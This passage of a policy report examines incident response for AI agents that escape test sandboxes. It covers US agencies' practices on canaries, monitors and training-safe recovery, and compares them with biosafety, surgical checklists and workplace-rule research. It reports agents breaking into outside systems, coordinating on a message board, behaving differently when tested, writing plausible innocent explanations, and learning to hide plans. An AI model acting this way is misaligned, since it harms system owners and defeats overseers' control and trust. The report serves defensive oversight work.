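| 5. Evidence | Keep the model, the environment and the logs, and have people verify the key facts |
| 6. Shutdown | Apply a written shutdown policy, cancel credentials and investigate similar agents |
| 7. Restart | Rebuild what the agent compromised, test the controls, and record the decision and the remaining risk |
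| 8. Affected parties | Notify the owners of every compromised system, and give their responders timelines and transcripts |
| 9. Government | Meet legal reporting duties, then report voluntarily to NIST and the NSA |
| 10. The public | Share details where appropriate, as early as feasible |

None of the ten practices covers conversation between staff and a model, which was the main concern of the first written rules. The agencies assume that an agent will often find and exploit weaknesses in its environment, and they ask staff to prepare for that.

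The control policy is the part closest to a standard operating procedure. Each organisation defines its own scenarios, writes down how it will respond to them, and builds software to enforce those responses. Its shutdown policy should also cover control failures and monitors that go down or are tampered with. Staff can then stop a run because they can no longer monitor the agent, without first proving that it misbehaved.

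The organisation assesses the risk before it starts a training run, evaluation or deployment, and one assessment can cover many runs. A company that launches thousands of runs in a few days could hardly assess each one separately. But a shared assessment can go out of date, as the UK institute's did. Like a safety case, it should lapse when the model or its tools change.

Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, notes that the agencies want executives to decide on a pause or restart only after learning the relevant risks. How well executives are briefed therefore matters as much as their approval. When OpenAI restarted its hacking tests in July, the leaders in charge of the response didn't know about the agents' message board, so another approval from equally uninformed people would have added little.

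Drills should cover detection, response, recovery and reporting. For example, a colleague could phone the public contact number and pretend to own a server that an agent is attacking. Staff would time how long the message takes to reach someone who can halt the run. A drill that begins with an alert on the responder's screen would not test how reports from outside reach the responder.

The agencies ask organisations to set their own criteria and scores for severity, and some of the practices may apply only to more serious incidents. The agencies list severity scores among the areas for future work, so for now each company can decide what counts as serious. Two companies could score and respond to the same event differently, so a regulator would learn little from comparing their totals.

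### People, monitors and evidence

Chris Painter, METR's president, told Congress in October that leading developers had come to rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor their models during testing, because people can't read all the data. BeyondTrust research reported by Lebanon24 gives an idea of how much agents do. In four weeks, coding agents sought to run about 1.28 million commands in response to some 132,000 requests, or nearly ten commands per request.

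The agencies accept software monitors but warn against relying on AI systems alone. They suggest placing canaries, which are decoys that reveal when an agent has gone beyond its limits. For example, if an agent uses a false password stored where it should not look, staff know it has crossed a boundary, whatever reasons it gives. Staff should also assume that a monitored model's output may contain an attack on the monitor.

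According to National Law Review, the agencies recommend that after an incident, people verify the key facts and use models from a different family to cross-check them. A model from the same family may share the first one's blind spots, just as near-identical Oracles might tell the same lie. When Anthropic searched for further break-ins, it used Claude to review the transcripts of Claude's own runs. Under this recommendation, another developer's model would have checked the important findings.

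The evidence to keep includes the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), intermediate versions, the test environment, and attempted actions that the system refused to carry out. Refused actions can be the earliest record of an agent looking for a way out of confinement, but they are easy to discard because they had no effect.

Such thorough records conflict with other duties, so National Law Review advises companies to reconcile them with privacy rules and existing deletion schedules before an incident. It also suggests that lawyers direct some investigations so that the findings stay legally privileged, meaning a court can't force the company to disclose them. Privilege protects the company in a lawsuit but may discourage it from sharing what other developers need to know. A company could keep the factual timeline it plans to share separate from the privileged legal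 advice.

### Restarting without teaching the wrong lesson

Before agents resume work, staff rebuild the system from versions they have verified and confirm that the stronger controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it. They also write down the remaining risk, because without that record it would be hard to tell later whether leaders had accepted a known danger or had never been told about it.

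Incidents during training need an extra precaution, which the agencies call "training-safe recovery". If a model breaks out and completes its task, and the software counts the run as a success, training strengthens the behaviour. If staff penalise the model for writing about its plan, it may learn to carry out such plans without writing about them. Restoring the server from a backup would not undo what the model has learned, so staff have to choose a recovery that neither rewards the behaviour nor makes it harder to detect.

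### How the agencies built the text

The agencies started from existing guidance for cybersecurity incidents. Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, traces NIST's guidance back to 1991. NIST published the main handbook, SP 800-61, in 2004 and its third revision in 2025. That revision is for every organisation's incident-response team but covers only cybersecurity incidents.

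Most recommendations in the new document cite the part of the older framework that supports them. For instance, the recommendation to limit an agent's access cites an existing rule on access permissions. Of the ten recommendations on technical controls, only the one on telling the agent its scope and restrictions has no such citation. Earlier guidance had little reason to cover this, because systems such as firewalls are not given instructions about what they may do.

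*США разработали протокол на случай выхода ИИ-агентов из-под контроля* describes the document as a common checklist of existing practices with no fundamentally new methods of protection. That is mostly fair, though the rules for test briefs and training-safe recovery go beyond ordinary computer security. Familiar methods also have the advantage that security staff already know how to use them.

The work began before the summer's incidents. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House called for the government to add AI to "existing incident response doctrine and best-practices" (quoted in Raunak and Cihon, *AI Incident Management*, 2026). On 14 May 2026 NIST held a workshop on the subject with more than 400 participants from government, industry, universities and civil society. According to MeriTalk, NIST warned in its report on the workshop, Internal Report 8621, that the usual sequence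 of incident response "may fracture or be incomplete" for AI.

ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* describes the gaps participants expected in incident response. Ordinary monitoring of networks and accounts may miss a change in a model's behaviour. Responders normally contain an intruder by isolating the affected machine, but an agent may have access to several connected services and keep working through the others. Responders also like to reproduce a failure to understand it, but an AI system may behave differently the second time. This is why the key practices call for staff to preserve so much.

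Participants also wanted contracts to state who must notify whom when several companies supply parts of one system. Such a term would have helped in the Irregular cases, where the developer and the contractor each had part of the information.

Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, also considers existing frameworks inadequate for AI. It warns that responders who can't tell how far an incident extends may suspend far more than they need to. The US agencies make this more likely by asking staff to pause similar agents automatically. Their rule suits a test, but it could do more damage at a hospital or bank that depends on the same agents for its daily work.

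Members of Task Group 8, part of a NIST-run consortium, commented on the key practices before publication. MeriTalk describes the group as a forum for organisations that develop and evaluate highly capable agents. Its members know what staff can realistically do during a run, and they also belong to the organisations that would have to carry out any stricter rule. NIST plans to extend SP 800-61 itself and is considering one part for cybersecurity incidents involving AI and another for misuse, malfunction and other harmful actions.

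### Guidance for those on the receiving end

In TechRadar, Mitiga's chief operating officer objects that the agencies wrote for the companies whose agents cause incidents and neglected the victims. Mitiga sells security services to potential victims, so it would gain if the agencies told them to do more. The article proposes ten changes, several of them for companies that use agents themselves. For example, these companies would give each agent its own short-lived credentials and keep a list of every agent and its owner.

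The article also criticises the definition for excluding actions caused by prompt injection, which count as instructed, even when the victim suffers the same damage. Its other criticism is that the layers the agencies want monitored don't include identity, meaning the accounts and access tokens through which an agent acts. A victim's own system records how an account is used, and the agent can't write that record itself, so it provides independent evidence.

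The objection about identity is a useful addition. The agencies do ask developers to accept reports from affected parties, notify those parties and share transcripts with their responders, so the charge of neglect goes too far. But the document sets no deadline for notification, and complying with its request for early disclosure is voluntary, so victims can't use it to get notice sooner. TechRadar reports that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach.

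The agencies don't appear to have answered the criticism publicly. They could reply that victims need ordinary security advice because they usually can't tell whether an intruder is a person or an agent. Hugging Face detected its intruder and called law enforcement without knowing which it was. The NSA had already published such advice, described in ExecutiveGov's *NSA Issues Cyber Hygiene Guidance for AI-Enhanced Threats* (2026). The NSA advises organisations to list what is on their networks, install security updates, require more than a password to log in, and divide the network into separate parts. These measures help keep an agent out, but they don't help anyone find out who is running the agent or persuade them to stop it.

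### What the law can enforce

The main laws on advanced AI require developers to have safety procedures and to report serious incidents, but they let developers decide most of what those procedures contain.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its fullest duties on developers that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. Such a company must publish a framework describing how it assesses catastrophic risks, responds to critical safety incidents and uses outside assessors. The framework must also describe how the company incorporates national standards and accepted best practices, so the company could have to explain what it does with the key practices. The law doesn't specify how many people must approve a run or when a responder must stop one.

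A developer can, however, be fined up to $1 million for breaking its own published framework. If the developer promises there that two people will approve every restart, that promise becomes enforceable. This gives companies a reason to be vague, because the state can check whether they followed precise steps, while a promise of "appropriate review" carries little legal risk. A regulator could weaken this incentive by asking to see the detailed procedure in confidence.

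New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach and takes effect in January 2027. The European Union's AI Act goes further on testing by requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods. Companies can sign the Act's Code of Practice to help show that they comply. The Code calls for qualified evaluation teams with enough time, computing power and access to the model.

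| Text | Status | Time allowed for a first incident report | What it settles about conducting a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| US key practices | Voluntary | None fixed for voluntary reports | Drills, checks by people and leaders' approval, but not the individual steps |
| California's SB 53 | Law | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Only what the company's own framework promises |
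| New York's RAISE Act | Law from January 2027 | 72 hours | Mainly what the company's own framework promises |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Law, with a voluntary code | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | Quality of methods, teams and resources, but no script for staff |

The reporting duties also depend on what counts as an incident. Most of California's categories require death, injury or a catastrophic risk that has come about. One covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A break-in that injures nobody might therefore be a control incident under the federal guidance but not be reportable in California. The Vanguard USA mentions a Senate bill, not yet law, that would require large AI suppliers to the Pentagon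 to report security incidents within 72 hours.

Private disputes may give the voluntary practices more force. Writing in National Law Review, Frances Green, a lawyer on a task force of NIST's consortium, expects the practices to become the benchmark for whether a company behaved reasonably, and to appear in contracts, insurers' questionnaires and lawsuits. Her prediction is plausible because a victim who sues could ask why the operator skipped a precaution that three agencies had recommended. But the court would consider this only after the harm, and many victims would first have to find out whose agent had harmed them.

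### Outside checks that companies agree to

On 29 September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on AI with President Trump at the White House. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. An external auditor could check whether staff follow the company's procedure, for instance by comparing the times of alerts with the times at which runs stopped. An evaluation of the model need not examine how staff respond.

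Earlier in September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators on the premises can watch a drill or ask responders why they dismissed an alert. But the company can end their access or restrict what they publish.

Critics cited by Johnson argue that Anthropic and OpenAI rely too heavily on a small group of little-known organisations such as METR and Redwood Research, and ask why the companies don't use established cybersecurity or incident-response firms. An inquiry into a control incident needs the skills of both groups. Security firms have more experience of reconstructing a break-in and questioning the staff who handled it, while METR and Redwood know more about why an agent behaves as it does, which was the main subject of their investigation at OpenAI.

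The inquiry's independence depends more on the evaluator's terms than on its reputation, since the company under investigation would normally choose and pay even a better-known firm. An evaluator is in a stronger position if it chooses which records to examine, can publish without the company's consent except for narrow security reasons, and keeps its access for a fixed period whatever it finds. Apollo Research's terms at OpenAI only partly meet the condition on publishing, because they restrict Apollo's use of conversations with employees.

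Government testers don't depend on the developer for money. *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models* (Gold, 2026) reports that the three companies agreed in May 2026 to give CAISI access to unreleased models. The centre had by then completed more than 40 evaluations. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Gold that the centre lacked the staff and computing power of the large technology companies. The agreements cover models, so they won't necessarily show the government what happens on a developer's night shift. Government evaluators also need procedures for their own staff, as the UK institute found when its agents began writing to strangers.

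## Do written procedures work? Evidence from laboratories, hospitals and other hazardous workplaces

After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Gold pointed out in *What went wrong* that biologists who experiment on dangerous viruses must follow strict rules to prevent leaks, but that no such rules exist for tests of AI agents. Other commentators compare AI testing with aviation or nuclear power. People in these fields have worked from written procedures for decades, and researchers have studied what happens when a procedure is missing or wrong, or when staff ignore it.

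### What a biosafety level requires

A laboratory that handles disease-causing microbes works at one of four biosafety levels, which govern the design of the room, who may enter it and what they wear. At level 2, the laboratory restricts access, and staff wear gowns, gloves and eye protection. Level 3 adds respirators and controls on airflow, according to Frieden's *Review of CDC Anthrax Lab Incident*, his testimony to Congress as director of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* (Garbuglia, Zulian and colleagues, 2026) adds that such a laboratory has two sets of doors and filtered air, and keeps its air pressure low so that air flows inwards. The level depends on the task as well as the microbe, so staff are supposed to assess each procedure separately.

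Many of these measures still work when somebody forgets a rule. For example, the air flows inwards whatever the staff do. But samples sometimes have to leave the room, and then safety depends on a written procedure for killing the microbes first.

In the United States, laboratories that hold the most dangerous microbes must report incidents to a federal programme that can inspect them. Rules elsewhere are often weaker. Garbuglia and colleagues cite a survey in which 32 of the 34 African countries with a level 3 laboratory lacked biosafety regulations, legislation or mandatory training. Nobody keeps a full international register, and published counts of level 4 laboratories range from 43 to 110. Gold's contrast is therefore fair for some countries but too favourable to biology as a whole.

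### The anthrax samples of June 2014

In June 2014 scientists at a CDC laboratory in Atlanta wanted to know whether a machine that identifies bacteria by their proteins could detect anthrax faster than existing methods. The machine was in a lower-security laboratory, so they had to kill the anthrax before sending samples out of their level 3 rooms. They borrowed a method from colleagues who had used it on *Brucella*, another bacterium. Unlike *Brucella*, anthrax forms spores, which survive chemicals that kill ordinary bacterial cells.

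According to CDC (2014), the scientists treated the samples with chemicals for ten minutes, then put a little of each on growth plates to check that nothing was alive. Their colleagues had recommended waiting 48 hours, but the scientist in charge understood it as 24. Nothing had grown by then, so the samples went to other laboratories over the following week. The scientist meant to sterilise the plates and throw them away, which would have hidden the mistake, but had trouble opening the steriliser's door and put them back in the incubator. On 13 June a second scientist took them out and found anthrax growing on one.

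The CDC put most of the blame on the lack of a written study plan approved by senior staff. A reviewer could have found at least two papers that called for filtering anthrax samples to remove spores. The reviewer could also have asked why the supervisor chose a dangerous strain for a pilot study that would have worked with a harmless one.

The laboratory had a written procedure for checking sterility, but it covered only DNA. The laboratory had tightened its rules for DNA after it mistakenly sent live anthrax to two other laboratories in 2006. The samples in 2014 contained proteins, so nobody applied those rules. The scientist knew that colleagues always filtered anthrax DNA, but assumed that this step was unnecessary because the borrowed method didn't include it. The changes made in 2006 had left the same danger in place for other types of sample. OpenAI's staff made a similar mistake in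 July 2026 when they fixed one flaw in a server and the agents got out through another.

Even if the scientist had followed the borrowed method exactly and waited the full 48 hours, the test could have come back clean and live spores could still have been sent out. The CDC couldn't say whether anything would have grown by then, because the treatment had damaged the bacteria and leftover chemicals may have slowed their growth.

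At first the CDC was treating or monitoring about 75 staff, according to CIDRAP's *CDC probes anthrax exposure at its research labs*. Frieden later said that the agency had recommended antibiotics for 81, and that only about half of them could have been exposed. None of them fell ill. They may not have inhaled any live anthrax, because the samples that left the laboratory had spent 24 hours in the chemicals, not ten minutes. When researchers later treated 50,000 spores for 24 hours, only four colonies grew.

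The response went badly as well. The CDC had no procedure for quickly identifying who had been near the samples. Its door records were incomplete because staff had followed colleagues through doors without swiping their own cards. For the first week nobody was clearly in charge, and some employees learned of the incident when they saw colleagues closing laboratories. A separate investigation by the US Department of Agriculture found that some staff had waited five days for a medical examination (Stobbe, 2014, *Second probe details more CDC anthrax lab problems*). It also found keys left in refrigerators containing anthrax (Begley and Morgan, 2014, *U.S. inspectors find further anthrax violations, mishandling*). These findings went beyond the CDC's own account, which is a good reason to have outsiders investigate AI incidents too.

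The CDC closed the laboratory and stopped all biological material from leaving its level 3 and level 4 laboratories. Each laboratory could resume transfers only after a review of its procedures. The new rules require a laboratory to prove that its method kills the microbe, to send written confirmation with each sample, and to have the receiving laboratory check again. The agency also decided to make one person accountable for laboratory safety, appoint outside advisers and put someone in command early in any serious incident.

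That spring, a CDC influenza laboratory had also accidentally contaminated a mild bird flu virus with a deadly one and sent it to another agency. The recipients reported the mistake on 23 May, but according to CDC records, the CDC's management didn't hear about it until 9 July, 47 days later. On 22 December, a technician on the Atlanta campus may have come into contact with live Ebola virus, according to another CDC report. The new procedures, even with the director's personal attention, had therefore not ended the problem within five months. Nobody knows how many incidents would have happened without the reforms, so they may still have helped.

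### How often people make the mistake

Garbuglia and colleagues cite a study of 309 cases of infection or escape from laboratories between 2000 and 2021, which linked 69.3% of them to procedural errors by staff. Stricter compliance would not necessarily have prevented all of these, because a "procedural error" can be a slip of the hand, a skipped step or a wrong procedure followed correctly, and each needs a different remedy. The figure also covers only cases that came to light, and most countries don't require laboratories to report them.

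Canada requires laboratories to report incidents involving human pathogens and toxins, as Balbontin, Gauthier and colleagues (2024) explain in *Canadian laboratory incidents with human pathogens and toxins*. *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021* counts 322 reported incidents that exposed 668 people, nine of whom became infected. Most of the nine were highly educated or had many years of experience. That is a reason not to rely on good staff alone, though it doesn't show that experience is useless, since experienced people may do more of the dangerous work.

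Even careful people make mistakes at a steady rate. Garbuglia and colleagues mention experiments in which people pipetting liquids made between 1 and 26 errors per 1,000 steps, depending partly on their experience. If errors are independent, a task with 100 such steps includes at least one error about 10% of the time at the lower rate (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰) and 93% of the time at the higher one. Telling people to be careful won't eliminate these errors, so a procedure also has to catch them after they happen.

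Alarms have the same weakness. One risk assessment, described in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed*, estimated that if a laboratory's exhaust fan failed, the chance of someone responding wrongly to the alarm was about 30 times the chance of the fan failing. This estimate comes from a model, and according to the same paper, there is little data on human reliability in laboratories. Still, it gives AI developers another reason to let software stop the most urgent runs before anyone answers the alarm.

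### The surgical checklist

Surgery provides a more direct test, because researchers have compared death rates before and after hospitals adopted a checklist. The surgical team goes through the World Health Organization's 19-item checklist aloud in three stages: before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating theatre. For example, they confirm the patient's identity and the planned operation, and later count the sponges and instruments.

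Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*, found that the death rate among surgical patients fell by almost half after eight hospitals introduced a checklist. The hospitals were in eight countries, some rich and some poor. Ontario later required its hospitals to report publicly how often they used one. Urbach and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, compared the three months before each hospital adopted a checklist with the three months after and found no statistically significant improvement.

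| | Haynes and colleagues | Urbach and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8 | 101 |
| Operations before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5%, then 0.8% | 0.71%, then 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0%, then 7.0% | 3.86%, then 3.82% |

Part of the difference may be chance or bias in the smaller study. The death rates in Haynes's study correspond to about 56 deaths before the checklist and 32 after. Staff also knew that researchers were watching them. Neither study had a control group, so other changes at the hospitals could have exaggerated or hidden the checklist's effect.

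Ontario's hospitals also had less room to improve, because their death rate before the checklist was lower than the one Haynes's hospitals reached after it. In the richer half of Haynes's hospitals, the fall in deaths was smaller and could have been due to chance. The Ontario data are compatible with anything from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a 3% increase, so they don't rule out a modest benefit, but they are hard to reconcile with a halving of deaths.

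The third explanation matters most for AI testing. Ontario's hospitals reported their own use of the checklist, and they said they used it in nearly every operation. Lucian Leape, a patient-safety specialist, argued in an editorial published with the study that many teams had probably not really carried it out. In Haynes's study, observers recorded whether teams performed six important safety steps. Teams performed all six in about 34% of operations before the checklist and 57% afterwards, so behaviour had changed, but teams still omitted at least one step in about 43% of operations.

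If a regulator made the US key practices compulsory and asked companies how often they followed them, it might soon receive figures close to 100%, because a government can get everyone to report a step much faster than it can get everyone to do it. A better record would contain something that is hard to produce without doing the step, such as the network's reply to a connection test.

### Two views of a rule

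Hale and Borys (2013), in *Working to rule or working safely?*, reviewed research since 1986 on workplace safety rules and found two very different views of why sensible people skip steps. In the first, experts work out the safe way to do a job, management imposes it as a limit on what staff may do, and any departure is bad behaviour to suppress. In the second, workers are the experts, and being good at the job largely means knowing how to adapt rules to conditions too varied for any document to cover.

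Rules imposed from above are easiest to justify where a mistake is catastrophic and the person on duty can't see the danger. In 1999, workers at a uranium plant in Tokaimura, Japan, poured far more solution into a tank than the approved procedure allowed, starting a nuclear chain reaction that killed two of them. The company had long used an unofficial manual that skipped approved steps, and each earlier batch that caused no accident probably made the shortcuts seem safer. Rules from above also help newcomers, who can't yet tell a harmless shortcut from a fatal one. Because the rules are explicit, a colleague or inspector can see when someone breaks them. Hartley, Dainty and colleagues, in *The fog of work*, add that the approach suits a small number of "golden rules" but deals badly with anomalies and can lead to a culture of blame.

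One argument for relying on skilled practice is that working conditions can make written procedures impractical. *Failure to adapt or adaptations that fail* (Dekker, 2003) describes aircraft mechanics who may have half an hour to prepare a plane with several faults, without the right parts to hand. They improvise to get it flying, and their managers take the signed form as proof that they followed the procedure. Dekker also cites a study of US aircraft carriers, which had an excellent safety record although crews wrote down little of how they worked. This evidence applies less well to AI laboratories, because a carrier's crew learns through constant practice at sea, whereas staff who test a new model may have only days to get to know it.

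Dekker also doubts statistics used to blame accidents on broken rules. In a study for an aircraft manufacturer, researchers named departures from basic procedure as a main factor in almost 100 accidents. But they looked only at flights that crashed, and pilots may depart from procedure just as often on flights that land safely. To show that departures cause accidents, researchers would have to count departures on both kinds of flight. The same objection applies to the 69.3% figure for laboratory cases, and to any AI company that studies its staff's shortcuts only after an incident.

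Workarounds carry risks if nobody outside the team hears about them. Boskeljon-Horst, De Boer and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Conflicts, Classical Management and Constructivism*, interviewed twelve members of a Dutch air force squadron and collected 33 situations in which goals such as safety, productivity and following the rules conflicted. Staff had found solutions to about two-thirds of them. One was harmless. Requesting land for an exercise involved a lot of paperwork, so staff put everything on a single page, which the rules allowed. But the researchers found no sign that anyone had checked the solutions for new risks, and the air force hadn't written any of them into its rules. The sample was small and came from a squadron the researchers had chosen for its ingenuity.

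### Two ways to fail

Dekker argues that when something unexpected happens, staff can go wrong by following a rule that no longer fits, or by departing from it in a way that makes things worse. Others will then blame them for inflexibility in the first case and disobedience in the second. If managers respond by demanding stricter compliance, staff will wait for more evidence before departing from a rule, and in an emergency they may not have time to collect it.

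His example of the first failure is a passenger jet that crashed near Halifax, Canada, in 1998 after a fire on board, killing all 229 people. The co-pilot wanted to descend quickly and dump fuel. The captain insisted on going through the checklists for smoke and fire, and delayed the decision on fuel. Canadian accident investigators concluded in 2003 that the crew couldn't have landed safely even if they had headed straight for the airport, which weakens the example. In Dekker's other, clearer example, US firefighters died at Mann Gulch in 1949 while running from a fire with their heavy tools, which their organisation required them to carry everywhere.

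The anthrax case shows how hard it can be to tell whether the failure was in following an unsuitable procedure or in departing from it. The scientist followed the *Brucella* method too closely in not using a filter, and departed from it by halving the waiting time. A rule to "follow the protocol" would have corrected only the waiting time, and that mistake may not have mattered.

Hartley and colleagues studied healthcare, construction and logistics, and found that all three used both rules set from above and the judgement of experienced workers. Organisations relied more on rules in controlled settings and more on workers' judgement where conditions kept changing. An AI test combines the two kinds of setting, because staff build and control the sandbox, but the agent may do things inside it that no one has seen before.

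### Where the comparison with laboratories breaks down

The growth plates used to check the anthrax in Atlanta may have given a false result because of leftover chemicals. Once a chemist finds such a fault, the same correction works every time, because anthrax doesn't respond to being checked. An AI model may recognise a test and behave differently because of it. It may also have read about the procedure, since developers and governments publish much of their safety practice. Staff therefore can't assume that a check will still work when the model is aware of it.

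When a model's transcript triggers an alert, the responder has to judge the model partly by reading what it wrote, which may include a plausible explanation of why nothing is wrong. Laboratory procedures don't have to address this problem, because a microbe can't try to persuade the person who responds to an alarm. Banks and prisons are better precedents, because their procedures assume that somebody may be trying to get around them.

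The most important difference is that new AI models gain new abilities. A laboratory that has proved that boiling anthrax for ten minutes kills it can rely on that method for years, because microbes seldom evolve fast enough to defeat it between experiments. But a precaution that was enough for the last AI model may not be enough for the next, as the UK institute found in July 2026. Proof that a method works is the most valuable part of the CDC's reforms, and AI testers need new proof for each new version of a model.

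In some ways AI testers have an easier job than laboratory staff. They can stop a run in seconds, but laboratory staff can't retrieve spores that have escaped into the air. The CDC had to use door records and people's memories to work out who had been near its samples, whereas software can log every connection an agent makes. Testers can also replay a run, as Anthropic did after its models' break-ins.

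AI companies could use these advantages to test their procedures with better methods than the surgical studies used. A company that launches thousands of runs a month could randomly assign batches to a shorter or longer pre-start checklist. It would plant harmless faults in some of the environments, such as a connection to a dummy outside server, and count how many of them the staff found with each checklist. Within weeks, the company would know whether the longer checklist catches more faults or just takes longer. It wouldn't learn how well either checklist catches faults that nobody thought to plant.

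### Which steps to fix

In *Safety regulation*, Hale, Borys and Adams distinguish rules by how much they leave to the person following them. "Don't let the agent affect outsiders" sets a goal. "Assess the risk before each new kind of test" tells staff how to reach a decision but not what to decide. "Halt the run if the agent contacts an outside address" prescribes an action. Action rules are the easiest to check, but they have the most exceptions, and following one can be dangerous if it doesn't fit the situation. Hale and colleagues note that organisations favour action rules for emergencies, when staff have little time to decide, and that expertise matters more in situations no rule covers.

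Preconditions suit fixed rules because staff can usually check them with a yes-or-no test, such as whether the sandbox can reach the internet. Record-keeping also suits fixed rules, because nobody knows beforehand which detail an investigator will need.

The argument for stop conditions depends on cost. Suppose a needless halt wastes £10,000 of work, while letting a dangerous run continue does £10 million of damage (both figures are invented). Halting is then cheaper on average whenever the chance of danger exceeds about 0.1% (10,000 ÷ 10,010,000). A responder reading an alert at three in the morning can't tell a 0.05% chance from a 0.5% chance. Staff should therefore decide in advance which events justify a halt, so that the responder only has to recognise them. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for alerts reflects the same difference in cost.

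Staff can still use their judgment to halt a run when no rule requires it, but they may not continue one when a rule requires them to stop. This largely removes Dekker's dilemma from the decision to halt, because an unnecessary halt usually loses only some work. Pilots don't have this option, since they can't stop a plane in mid-air. Halting an AI test can sometimes cause problems, though, if the agent has got into someone else's system and is halfway through changing it, so staff then need to contact the owner as well as halt the run.

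| Step | Fixed rule or judgment? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Testing the sandbox before the start | Fixed | A test gives a clear answer |
| Halting at a named event | Fixed | Time is short and a needless halt is usually cheap |
| Keeping records | Fixed | Nobody can predict which detail will matter |
| Designing a new kind of test | Judgment, with a second person's review | A borrowed method may not fit, as with the anthrax |
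| Following up a surprising answer in an interview | Judgment, within limits on what the interviewer may promise | A script can't foresee the answer |
| Reading an ambiguous transcript | Judgment, while the run is paused | The same words can have several explanations |
| Restarting | Fixed conditions first, then judgment | Passing the checks doesn't prove that staff found every fault |

### Reading an ambiguous transcript

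Suppose an agent repairing a server finds a password in an old file and uses it to log in to a machine that the test brief doesn't mention. It writes that the machine "probably holds the backup". The agent may have misunderstood the brief, or it may be looking for a way out and have written an innocent reason. Under a fixed rule, staff can halt the run because of the login alone. But they need to know which explanation is right to decide whether to correct the brief, search other runs for the same behaviour or warn the developer's leaders, and they can't work that out from a list of forbidden words.

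Experts can misinterpret a model's behavior even when they have plenty of time, as Anthropic did when it first explained why its models had attacked real systems. A reader should therefore record a first interpretation as a guess, along with the evidence that would change it.

Dekker wants organisations to train people to judge when a rule doesn't fit, but admits that nobody knows very well how to do this. AI companies could start with transcripts from past incidents whose causes they have since established, mixed with transcripts from harmless runs. Two people would read each transcript separately and write down what they would do. If they often disagree about a certain kind of transcript, the company could look for a test that distinguishes between the possible explanations for the model's behaviour, such as replaying the run with a clearer brief.

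Procedures also have to change as staff learn. Hale and Borys propose that the people who follow a rule should help to write it and discuss it regularly with their supervisors, who pass problems on to technical and legal experts. They offered this idea for others to test. Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues suggest discussing each deliberate departure from a rule afterwards, including what the person achieved and what new risk it created. An AI company could take these cases from its written record of deviations. If three operators in a month have skipped the same check, their supervisor should find out whether it takes too long, whether it no longer catches anything, or whether skipping it has caused no harm only by luck.
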